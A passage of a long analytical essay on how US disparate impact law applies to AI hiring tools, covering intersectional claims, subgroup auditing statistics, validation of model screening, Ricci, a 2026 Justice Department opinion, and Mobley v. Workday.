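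The layoff rule in *DeGraffenreid*, by contrast, was neutral on its face. *Race and Sex in Antidiscrimination Law* describes the plaintiffs' theory as disparate impact, and *Jefferies* doesn't fully answer the judge's objection in that kind of case. In a footnote, the Fifth Circuit said that the number of female supervisors might be some evidence against discrimination, "especially in a disparate impact case", but was not enough to decide a dispute over one promotion.

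In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, an earlier Ninth Circuit case, a Black woman brought a disparate impact claim on behalf of Black female employees. The court held that she could not also adequately represent Black men or white women. Such a plaintiff can define her group by both race and sex, but she then has to base her statistics on fewer people.

The most direct support for combined impact claims is the Tenth Circuit's decision in *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk, LLC* (2020). A company bought a Colorado casino, laid off many of its workers and advertised 59 open positions. Eight women aged 40 or over claimed, among other things, that the layoffs had a disparate impact on older women. The trial court dismissed the claim because it thought Title VII did not allow claims combining sex and age.

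The Tenth Circuit reinstated the impact claim but upheld the dismissal of the women's treatment claim under the same statute. It also stated that Title VII covers combinations of race and sex, and supported this by quoting *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a disparate impact case in which the Supreme Court said that treating some members of a group well does not allow an employer to discriminate against others in the group.

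*Frappied* leaves open what statistics the women would need for their disparate impact claim, because the casino's only objection to it was that sex-plus-age claims don't exist. The Tenth Circuit also relied heavily on *Bostock*, which focuses on individuals, while a disparate impact claim requires comparing groups. The court chose older men as the comparison group for older women because Title VII does not protect age. An auditor following the four-fifths rule would instead compare older women with whichever sex-and-age group had the highest rate.

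The Third Circuit's *Karlo* decision, which let workers over 50 bring their own disparate impact claim, also helps plaintiffs in subgroups. But it concerned a narrower range of a single trait, age, under a statute other than Title VII, and McAllister (2019), in *Subgroup Analysis in Disparate Impact Age Discrimination Cases*, found subgroup claims hardest to bring in age cases. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether Title VII allows claims based on a combination of traits.

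*Lam's Legacy* cites figures showing that workers who allege intersectional discrimination lose 96% of their cases, while those who allege discrimination based on one trait lose 73%. The two sets of cases may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that judges reject claims because they combine traits.

### How quickly the groups multiply

New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools under Local Law 144 avoid the legal dispute by requiring impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The auditor divides each combined group's rate by the highest rate among the combined groups, so an audit of the opening example would have to publish the 0.67 ratio.

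The rules use seven racial and ethnic categories, which make 14 groups when combined with two sexes. This table shows how a pool of 1,000 applicants divides as an auditor adds traits. The last column gives the z-score for the gap between a rate of 60% in one group and 40% in another, assuming all groups are equally large.

| Traits | Groups | Applicants per group | z for 60% v. 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
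| Sex | 2 | 500 | 6.3 |
| Sex and race | 14 | 71 | 2.4 |
| Also age (under 40, or 40 and over) | 28 | 36 | 1.7 |
| Also disability (yes or no) | 56 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Also religion (five categories) | 280 | 4 | 0.5 |

With three traits, a gap of 20 percentage points is no longer statistically significant, even before any correction for multiple comparisons. The problem is worse in real pools, because the groups are far from equal in size. If 1% of 1,000 applicants are Native American and half of those are women, there are only five Native American women.

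Under Local Law 144, an auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. Readers can therefore still calculate the missing ratio.

However, the exception depends on a group's share of the data, not the number of people in it. In a pool of 1,000, it covers groups of fewer than 20, whose rates would be very imprecise. In a dataset as large as the 4.2 million applications to pymetrics' customers, it could cover a group with 80,000 applications, which is more than enough for a precise estimate.

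### Searching for the worst gap

An auditor may not know in advance which combinations to check. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed having an algorithm search for the subgroup with the worst disparity. The auditor first specifies a large class of possible subgroups, such as every group that a simple formula can define from the applicants' protected traits. The algorithm then looks for the one with the largest value of

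share of applicants in the subgroup × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate|

A developer can use the result to retrain the model. The training algorithm adjusts the model, then the search algorithm finds the worst remaining subgroup, and these two steps repeat until no subgroup exceeds a chosen limit.

The method requires the auditor to have recorded the relevant traits. It also requires a class of subgroups that isn't too rich for the amount of data, because otherwise the search will find gaps that are due only to chance. Finally, the algorithm must be able to find the worst subgroup. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is computationally hard in the worst case, so in practice they used an approximate method, which can miss a gap.

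Multiplying by the subgroup's share prevents tiny groups from dominating the search, but also gives them less protection. In the opening example, Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their rate is 10 points below average, so the value is 0.025. If a group made up 2% of the applicants and the model rejected all of them, the value would be 0.01. A developer who set the limit at 0.02 would have to fix the disparity for Black women but not the one for the smaller group.

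### Borrowing data from similar groups

Hierarchical models are a way to estimate rates for small groups without ignoring them. The estimate for Black women combines their own selection rate with a prediction based on the rates for Black people and for women. The weight on their own rate is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of people in the group and σ² is the variance of a single decision, which is 0.25 when the selection rate is near 50%. τ (tau) is how far combined groups typically are from the prediction.

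In the opening example, the prediction for every group is 50%. If τ is 5 percentage points, these are the estimates for Black women with an observed rate of 40%.

| Black women in the data | Weight on their own rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 49.1% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 40.9% |

For a subgroup of 10 people, the model gives almost no weight to the observed rate, which is reasonable because one more selection would raise that rate from 40% to 50%. The estimate for a subgroup of 1,000 depends almost entirely on the observed rate rather than the prediction.

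The method assumes that the groups are similar enough for data on one to improve the estimates for the others. If an employer treats one small group unusually badly, the model will pull that group's estimate towards the others and understate the harm. A model with terms for race and sex but none for their combinations is worse, because it would estimate 50% for all four groups however much data it had, which is the same mistake the trial judge made in *DeGraffenreid*.

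The choice of τ can also determine whether a tool passes. With 100 people per group and τ at 5 points, the estimated rates are 45% and 55%, so the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82. With τ at 10 points, the estimates are 42% and 58%, and the ratio is 0.72. An auditor should publish the raw counts alongside the estimates so that an employer can't pass the four-fifths rule just by choosing a particular statistical model.

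### Synthetic applicants

An auditor who writes the résumés can put 1,000 applicants in every group, including groups that rarely appear in a real pool, but it is hard to signal a combination of traits. A first name and surname can suggest a Black woman, but they don't reliably suggest that she is 60 or has a disability. Morla and colleagues left age out of their test of AI agents for this reason. They would have had to state age in the profile rather than signal it through a name, so a difference between groups might partly reflect how the auditor conveyed each trait.

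Adding more explicit signals can also turn a test résumé into a caricature. A résumé that mentions a Native American women's association, a disability support group and a graduation date in 1985 makes the combination of traits clear, but few real applicants would write one like it. The model might respond to the stereotype or detect that it is being tested. If a signal is too weak, the model may not detect the trait, and the auditor could mistake the result for equal treatment.

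A paired test cannot detect the kind of disparity in *DeGraffenreid*, because it would compare employees with the same hiring date. To find a similar effect in a model, an auditor needs profiles that reproduce how experience, education and career gaps differ between real groups.

### What audits of combined groups have found

In the largest of these audits, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* reports that the models generally scored women higher than men with similar résumés, but scored Black men lower than similar white men. The differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. A test of race alone would have understated the penalty for Black men by averaging their scores with those of Black women.

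Other audits have found different groups doing worst. Haim and colleagues, cited by Morla and colleagues, asked for advice using 42 prompt templates and found that names associated with Black women got the least favourable answers. In Morla and colleagues' hiring test, white male names scored slightly lower than the others. The audits used different tasks and models, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but an auditor can't safely test only the group that did worst in an earlier audit.

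A low score for one combined group also doesn't prove that the combination itself has an effect. If a model gave every Black applicant 2 extra points and every woman 3, white men would score lowest, but separate tests of race and sex would find both effects. To detect an effect of the combination, the auditor has to check whether the gap between men and women differs by race.

Gao and colleagues collected the data for this check but reported only the separate gaps for gender and race. They gave each model applicants with Black male, Black female, white male and white female names, and paired men with women of the same race. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 percentage points and showed no significant racial gap. That result could mean that it favoured women by 5.80 points among both Black and white applicants, or that it favoured Black women over Black men by 11.6 points and treated white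 men and women alike.

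## Who must justify a disparity, and how

Even a gap between groups that an auditor has measured carefully gets a plaintiff through only the first step of a disparate impact case. The rest of the case depends a good deal on who has to prove what.

Congress set the current burdens of proof in 1991, when it overrode the part of *Wards Cove* that required plaintiffs to disprove an employer's justification. The Office of Legal Counsel summarises the burdens under the amended Title VII in three steps.

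| Step | Who has the burden | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Plaintiff | A particular employment practice causes a disparate impact |
| Business necessity | Employer | The practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Plaintiff | Another practice would reduce the disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it |

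The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, as is often the case with AI tools. If nobody knows whether a model's rankings predict good work, the employer should lose on business necessity, because it had to prove that they do.

Suppose the example employer uses its model in two stages. The model ranks résumés and shortlists those near the top. It then summarises each shortlisted résumé for a manager, who decides whom to interview.

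### Which practice caused the gap

Over a year, the employer gets these results from 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants.

| Stage | White | Black | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model shortlists | 400 of 1,000 | 280 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Manager interviews from the shortlist | 200 of 400 | 168 of 280 | 1.20 |
| Whole process | 200 of 1,000 | 168 of 1,000 | 0.84 |

The whole process passes the four-fifths rule, and its gap isn't statistically significant (z is about 1.8). The shortlist fails the rule, and its gap is significant (z is about 5.7). A plaintiff would do better to challenge the shortlist, which *Connecticut v. Teal* allows. The Supreme Court held in that case that an employer can't defend a discriminatory test by pointing to a balanced final result. The manager's choices helped the Black applicants on the shortlist but not those the model had left off.

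The shortlist depends on the model, the prompt and the cutoff, and the "particular employment practice" could be any of these. An employer can have a model judge the same 2,000 résumés again with one instruction changed and no memory of the first round, which it can't do with a human recruiter. If the disparity disappears when the employer shortens the prompt, the prompt contributed to it. The cutoff contributed if the disparity is large when the top 10% are shortlisted but small when the top 40% are.

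Sometimes no single element causes the disparity. The realistic company details that produced gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests, for example, might have no effect on another model. A plaintiff is therefore safer challenging the whole combination, such as ranking résumés with a particular model and instructions and then shortlisting everyone above a particular cutoff. But a ruling on that combination would have little bearing on other employers who use the same model differently.

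Title VII also allows a plaintiff to treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". The manager's stage might qualify if the employer didn't save the summaries, because nobody could then tell how much they influenced the manager. If the employer did save them, an expert could compare them across groups, and a court might expect the plaintiff to provide that comparison. An employer that proves one element didn't cause the disparity doesn't have to justify that element.

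### Showing that a model's judgement is job-related

Employers usually prove that a selection procedure is job-related through validation, a study of whether its results are related to the work. They can use three kinds of evidence under the Uniform Guidelines, which the Office of Legal Counsel quotes in its opinion.

| Kind of validity | What the data must show | What this could mean for the résumé tool |
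|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | The results predict important parts of job performance | People the model ranked higher later do better work |
| Content | The procedure is representative of important parts of the job | Hard to show, because having a good résumé is not part of most jobs |
| Construct | The procedure measures a trait that matters for success in the job | The model's "leadership" ratings agree with other measures of leadership, and the job requires it |

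A general-purpose model's scores on public benchmarks provide none of this evidence. A model may pass law and medical exams but be poor at predicting which applicants will make good warehouse supervisors. Such a model also lacks the link to a particular job that pymetrics tried to build by comparing applicants with an employer's current staff.

A criterion study is the most direct way to test a ranking. The employer could have the model score the résumés of people already hired, then compare the scores with their later performance. But a small employer may not have enough hires. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, the correlation between score and performance has to be at least 0.36 with 30 employees, but only 0.14 with 200. The study also leaves out everyone the employer rejected, and if managers' reviews favour one group, a model that scores that group higher will look accurate.

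Validation is easier when the task requires less judgment. If the employer uses the model only to check whether nursing applicants hold a licence, the requirement is obviously job-related, and a person can check a sample of the model's answers. The employer still has to show that the model doesn't miss licences more often for one group. A prompt that asks for "the strongest candidates" is much harder to validate, because the employer hasn't said what "strongest" means and the model may weigh factors the employer would never have chosen.

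### When the model or prompt changes

A validation study covers the procedure the employer tested. An employer can rewrite a prompt in minutes, and a vendor can replace the model behind a product, so the validated version may not stay in use for long.

Close agreement between the old and new versions doesn't solve this. Suppose the old model's scores had a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, and the new model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the old ones. The possible range for the new model's correlation with performance is

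0.3 × 0.8 ± √[(1 − 0.3²)(1 − 0.8²)]

or −0.33 to 0.81. Even if the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.95, the new model's correlation with performance could be as low as −0.01. Such an extreme result is unlikely, but the employer can't rule it out from the agreement between the models alone. The part of the old scores that predicted performance was small, and the new model could have lost exactly that part.

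If the employer kept the résumés and performance records from the first study, it can recheck the new version on them and recalculate the gap between groups the same day. But it shouldn't choose a prompt and validate it on the same records, because the prompt that does best out of 50 on one set of employees will probably do worse on the next set.

### Many possible alternatives

A plaintiff who challenges a generative tool can propose a different prompt, whereas one who challenges a written exam may have to propose a new exam that nobody has given. With five models, ten prompts and four cutoffs, there are 200 possible procedures, and an expert with the résumés could run them all. In Zollo and colleagues' résumé experiment, switching to another model cut the gap in simulated interview rates by more than half.

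A large search can also produce alternatives that only appear better. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true gap of 5 points, and an expert tests each on its own sample of 500 applicants per group. If about half of applicants pass, the prompt with the best result will, on average, appear to favour the disadvantaged group by about 1 point. The expert should therefore test that prompt again on new résumés.

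The alternative must also serve the employer's purpose. To show that it does, the expert needs the same kind of performance data the employer needs for validation, which usually only the employer has. Even with that data, the two sides may disagree about how much lost accuracy is acceptable, as Upstart and its monitor did.

The problem is harder when a vendor has trained its own large screening model and won't share it. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that a plaintiff would seemingly have to train a rival model of similar quality, which few could afford. They propose that the plaintiff instead show that a better model exists, without building it.

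### Estimating alternatives from small models

The method depends on the trade-off between a model's prediction error and the gap between groups. The Pareto frontier is a curve showing the lowest error that a model of a given size can achieve at each possible gap. A model on the frontier can't reduce its gap without making more errors. If the vendor's model is some distance from the frontier, the vendor could have reduced the gap without losing accuracy.

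Tracing the frontier for large models would normally mean training many of them. Cen and colleagues derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts the frontier for a large model from the results of small ones. In simplified form, it is

L(Δ) = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + h(Δ)

L is the lowest error when the two groups' average scores differ by Δ, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of training examples. The function h contains three more constants and determines the shape of the curve. Since N and D don't appear in h, a larger model or more data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. Researchers can therefore find the shape using small models and use the other terms to calculate how far to move the curve.

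An auditor would apply the method like this:

1. Train small models on a sample of the vendor's training data, each with a different penalty for the gap between groups.
2. Measure every model's error and gap on test data, and fit the seven constants to the best results.
3. Enter the size of the vendor's model and the amount of data behind it to estimate the frontier for models of that scale.

The auditor can then estimate how much smaller the vendor's gap could have been at the same level of error. The formula can also estimate how large a model and how much data the vendor would have needed to reach a given error and gap. If these are a small fraction of what the vendor used, it is hard to argue that the alternative was infeasible. The vendor has to give the auditor two figures and some data, but not the model.

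Because there are seven constants to fit, an auditor could in theory need only seven small models. In their test, Cen and colleagues used 100 penalty settings and trained a model three times with each. They used synthetic data (10,000 examples with 20 features) and varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. The curves matched the results well, though several different sets of constants fitted about equally well.

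The researchers call the method conservative because better ways of training the small models could only reveal more room for improvement. That is true of the small models' own frontier, but extrapolating to a model thousands of times larger could overestimate or underestimate the room for improvement, and the method doesn't yet provide a margin of error. Nobody knows whether a court would accept such an estimate as proof of an alternative. Cen and colleagues suggest it could at least support a plaintiff's request for access to the vendor's model.

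The method is less suited to the example employer, which uses a general-purpose model that nobody trained to predict hiring outcomes. The plaintiff in that case can test other models on the market instead. Cen and colleagues also note that an equally effective competing product with a smaller disparity would make the estimate unnecessary.

### Acting on a gap

An employer that finds a racial gap might want to fix it before anyone sues, but making a decision because of race can itself be disparate treatment. *Ricci v. DeStefano* is the main case on conflicts between disparate impact and disparate treatment.

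In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants or captains. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of white candidates and 31.6% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. On the captain exam, the rates were 64% and 37.5%, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results. A group of mostly white firefighters who had passed then sued the city.

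In Ricci v. DeStefano, the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding their promotion exam results. It held that the city had done so because of race, which Title VII forbids unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The pass-rate ratios were far below four-fifths, but that established only the first step of a disparate impact claim. The exams were job-related, and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid alternative that it had refused to adopt.

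An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.70 in its shortlist therefore can't discard the shortlist because of that number alone. It would also need strong evidence that it would lose a disparate impact claim on business necessity or less discriminatory alternatives. An employer that never validated its model may find such evidence more easily than New Haven could, because New Haven had paid for a carefully designed exam.

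The Court did, however, allow employers to consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. The timing of changes to a résumé tool therefore matters a great deal.

| What the employer does | Likely position under *Ricci* and Title VII |
|---|---|
| Compares models on old résumés and chooses one before advertising a job | Test design, which *Ricci* allows |
| Finds a gap and chooses a different model for future vacancies | Closer to test design, though less clearly protected |
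| Ranks real applicants, dislikes the racial mix and ranks them again | Needs a strong basis in evidence |
| Adds points for one race or gives it a lower cutoff | Forbidden if the ranking counts as an employment-related test |

The last row comes from another part of the 1991 amendments, which bars employers from altering test results on the basis of race, sex and other protected traits. The ban still applies when an employer uses a prompt to tell a model to add bonus points for those traits.

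Generative tools make it easy to cross the line between designing a selection process and changing its results. New Haven would have needed months to write and give new exams, while an employer using these tools can rank its applicants again in seconds and might think of the first ranking as a draft. But if it keeps changing the prompt until the shortlist of real applicants has the racial mix it wants, some people lose interviews because of their race. The Court in *Ricci* stressed that the firefighters had spent time and money preparing. Most job applicants have done less and don't know their rank, so a court could see their position as weaker, but it would be risky for an employer to rely on that.

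The reason for a change matters as well as its timing. If a paired test shows that the model scores résumés lower when they have Black-sounding names, an employer that removes names from every résumé is treating applicants alike, regardless of how selection rates change. Choosing a model because its selection rates are equal across racial groups is harder to defend, because the employer has chosen it for its racial results.

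### The Justice Department's opinion

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII puts unconstitutional pressure on employers to do what New Haven did. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had asked for the opinion.

The argument starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or push others to do so. Nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. If unequal effects alone can make an employer liable, employers have a reason to track their results by race and adjust their decisions to keep those results close. The government would then be causing race-based decisions that it could not lawfully make itself.

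Justice Scalia raised this conflict in a concurrence in *Ricci*, and the majority left it open. In 2015 the Court allowed disparate impact claims in housing but warned that liability based only on statistics would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it held that part of the Voting Rights Act imposes liability only with a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

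The Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VII more narrowly to avoid concluding that the statute itself is unconstitutional. Under that reading, a disparity matters only as a way to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination, which changes each step of the disparate impact test.

| Step | Established reading | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The plaintiff shows that a practice causes the disparity | The plaintiff must also exclude external factors and the employer's other practices, starting with the complaint |
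| Business necessity | The employer proves that the practice is job-related, often through validation | Selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and only arbitrary ones with no plausible link to the job fail |
| Less discriminatory alternative | The plaintiff shows an alternative that serves the employer's legitimate needs | The alternative must be equally effective, including in cost, and reasonable doubts favour the employer |

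The first change would hurt plaintiffs most at the start of a case, when they would have to explain how the tool caused the disparity before getting access to the model, its prompt or its cutoff. A rejected applicant rarely knows even which model the employer used.

The presumption of job-relatedness is the most important change for AI. The Office of Legal Counsel gives background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements as examples of practices it covers. AI tools aren't on the list, but a model that ranks résumés by suitability plausibly has something to do with the job, so the presumption would probably cover it. If so, the employer would not need a validation study. The Office calls the Uniform Guidelines' requirements for such studies unlawful and objects to how detailed they are, with 34 "essential" items of documentation for criterion-related validity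 alone.

Duke Power, the employer in *Griggs*, also required aptitude tests and diplomas. The Office of Legal Counsel reconciles its view with that case by pointing to a serious risk of intentional discrimination at the plant, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had intentionally discriminated.

The statute's text weakens the case for the stricter test for alternatives. Congress tied the concept of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the phrase "equally effective" from *Wards Cove*, though it can also cite similar language from four justices in *Watson* a year earlier.

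Together, the last two changes would protect an employer that never tested its model. The model would count as job-related without evidence, and the plaintiff would have to prove that another model was as effective as the employer's, even though nobody had measured how effective the employer's model was.

The opinion would also make it riskier to correct a gap. Under *Ricci*, an employer that discards results needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable, and that evidence is much harder to find if almost every selection procedure is lawful. The Office of Legal Counsel also says that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer could break the law by choosing the model with the smallest racial gap before putting it to use, even though *Ricci* allows employers to consider fairness when they design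 a test.

### Replies to the opinion

Supporters of the opinion think it frees employers to hire on merit. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the Justice Department's announcement that businesses could now "hire based on performance". The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, also welcomed the opinion, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

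A group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on July 1. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports their main objections:

- Since 1964, Title VII has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is not a test of motive.
- The opinion relies heavily on Scalia's concurrence, which no other justice joined, and ignores how the *Ricci* majority reconciled the two theories.
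- It offers no evidence that disparate impact law actually pushes employers into race-based decisions.
- *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw voting districts, which is very different from a neutral hiring rule.

The former officials also warned that the opinion would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, adds that employers have their own reason to want such checks, because a tool that can't predict performance rejects good workers. She cites a trucking company that rejected women because of a test, with no evidence that the test was related to the job. Many of the women had already done the work successfully. In 2021 the EEOC used disparate impact law to win relief for them. Under the new presumption, the women would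 have had to show that the test had no plausible connection with driving a truck.

The former officials have the better argument on the text of the statute, because Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour largely reverses that burden. The constitutional question is more open. The Court expressly left it undecided in *Ricci*, and *Callais* shows that the current Court is willing to narrow a civil rights statute to avoid a similar conflict. The evidence on how employers behave is mixed. New Haven did what the Office of Legal Counsel fears, but it lost, and *Ricci* now deters others from doing the same.

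### Whom the opinion binds

The opinion does not bind courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue under the established reading. Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies it binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all of them, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Executive agencies customarily treat the office's opinions as controlling, which supports the broader view. The difference is small for most employers, since the EEOC is the agency that would investigate them.

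Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep validating their selection criteria because state and local agencies can also enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter than Title VII. Because the Constitution doesn't treat age as it treats race, the opinion doesn't affect age discrimination claims, which are part of Derek Mobley's case against Workday.

Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that defendants will start using the opinion's arguments in court. According to Bloomberg Government, legal scholars and attorneys see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to revisit *Griggs*. But overruling *Griggs* alone would not end disparate impact claims, because Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Court would also have to strike down that part of the statute or read it as narrowly as the Justice Department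 does.

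## Which laws reach which outputs

As of December 2026, an applicant rejected by a model can still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII, but the federal agencies that used to bring such cases have stopped. Several states, by contrast, have made rules for AI in hiring. Most of these laws cover decision outputs. They treat advisory text inconsistently, and hardly any cover open content.

### The federal withdrawal

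In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, in which he told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and told the attorney general to begin repealing the regulations those cases rely on. He also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state versions of the doctrine. The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using the theory in their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government.

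In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI. If a police department that the Justice Department funds used a model to sort crime reports, and the model ranked reports from Black neighbourhoods as less urgent, residents would have to prove intentional discrimination to win under Title VI.

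The EEOC planned to publish its withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the agency had sent the withdrawal to the White House for review. As of early December, there were no reports that it had been published, so the four-fifths rule appears to remain official EEOC guidance.

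The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has already removed the guidelines from its own regulations. It still requires hiring tests to be job-related and based on a sound analysis of the job. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* dates the change to July 31 and predicts little effect on private employers.

Withdrawing the guidelines wouldn't change the statute. As the National Law Review explains, employers would still have to prove business necessity, but they would lose the officially approved method for proving it. Courts might keep using that method.

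A separate EEOC proposal would end employers' duty to keep records that show how selection procedures affect each race and sex. This could matter more to auditors than the loss of the four-fifths rule, because they can compare selection rates without the rule, but not if the employer never recorded its applicants' race and sex.

On October 28 the EEOC also voted to rescind its narrower 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, in which it had warned that blanket bans on applicants with criminal records could have a disparate impact. An employer that tells a model to reject everyone with a conviction faces the same risk of private lawsuits as before, but no federal document now describes that risk.

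### What private plaintiffs can still do

An applicant who wants to sue under Title VII must first file a charge with the EEOC. If the agency doesn't pursue the charge, it issues a notice that allows the applicant to go to court. Unlike the agency, the applicant can't demand an employer's records before suing. This is a serious disadvantage in AI cases because applicants see only their own rejections and can't calculate a selection rate from those.

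Employers have responded to the withdrawal in different ways. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits in recent years. One had also seen more interest in analyses that combine race, sex and age, partly from employers checking how their practices affect white men. A lawyer who advises employers warned against changing too much, because courts are unlikely to hear many disputes over today's decisions before President Trump's term ends.

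Disparate impact claims have a weaker legal basis in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, but its text doesn't spell out a disparate impact test. The test was in Regulation B, which implements the act. By June 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, had removed the test.

*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes two other changes. The bureau narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, which had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when placing branches or advertising. It also prohibited some types of credit programme designed to reduce racial disparities. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents two organisations that sued on October 29 over the changes. Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's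 *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Other agencies are unlikely to step in. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices some nonbank lenders, has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, August 2026). A borrower could still argue that the credit statute itself covers disparate impact, but the Supreme Court has never decided that question, and the borrower would have to argue against the bureau's current rules.

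Disparate impact claims are more secure under housing law, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. An agency can repeal its own regulations but cannot overturn that ruling, so renters can still bring cases like the one against SafeRent over its tenant scores.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading private case on AI hiring tools, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 under three federal statutes, which cover race, age and disability. Workday supplied software to the companies that rejected him. The main legal difficulty was that Workday didn't employ him or make those decisions itself.

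In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Title VII's definition of an employer includes its agents. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed Workday the traditional hiring work of rejecting some candidates and recommending others, and the judge held that a company doing this work could be liable whether it used people or software. She contrasted such a company with one that sells a spreadsheet or email program that employers happen to use in hiring.

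In 2025 the judge in the Workday case allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights law didn't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reported that the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country instead.

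The California claims make vendor liability less dependent on the federal courts. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), the state's Supreme Court had already held that a company acting as an employer's agent can itself be liable under the state's employment discrimination law. The case involved a medical screening firm, not AI.

None of these rulings finds that Workday's tools are biased. They establish only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make Workday liable.

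The case also isn't really about generative AI. Mobley's applications go back to 2017, before employers could buy anything like a modern language model. The tools in the case score or match applicants, for example by comparing the skills in an application with those in a job posting. A model could do this with or without generating text, and the agency theory would be the same.

The theory is harder to apply to a developer of general-purpose models. A company that builds a résumé screener on someone else's model and sells it to employers is a lot like Workday. The developer of the underlying model is more like the spreadsheet company, especially if it doesn't know the model is used for hiring. But a language model asked for "the strongest candidates" supplies most of the criteria itself, while a spreadsheet applies criteria the employer typed in. No ruling in *Mobley* settles whether the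 developer's difference from Workday matters more than its difference from the spreadsheet company.

### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation. The city's rules limit it to employers that rely on that output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that description.

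This makes compliance hard to measure. Soon after enforcement began in July 2023, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted the required notice. An outsider couldn't tell whether the others had broken the law, used no such tool, or concluded that their tool didn't count.

The city relies mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of its enforcement. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A law that depends on complaints is poorly suited to AI screening, because rejected applicants usually don't know that a model was involved.

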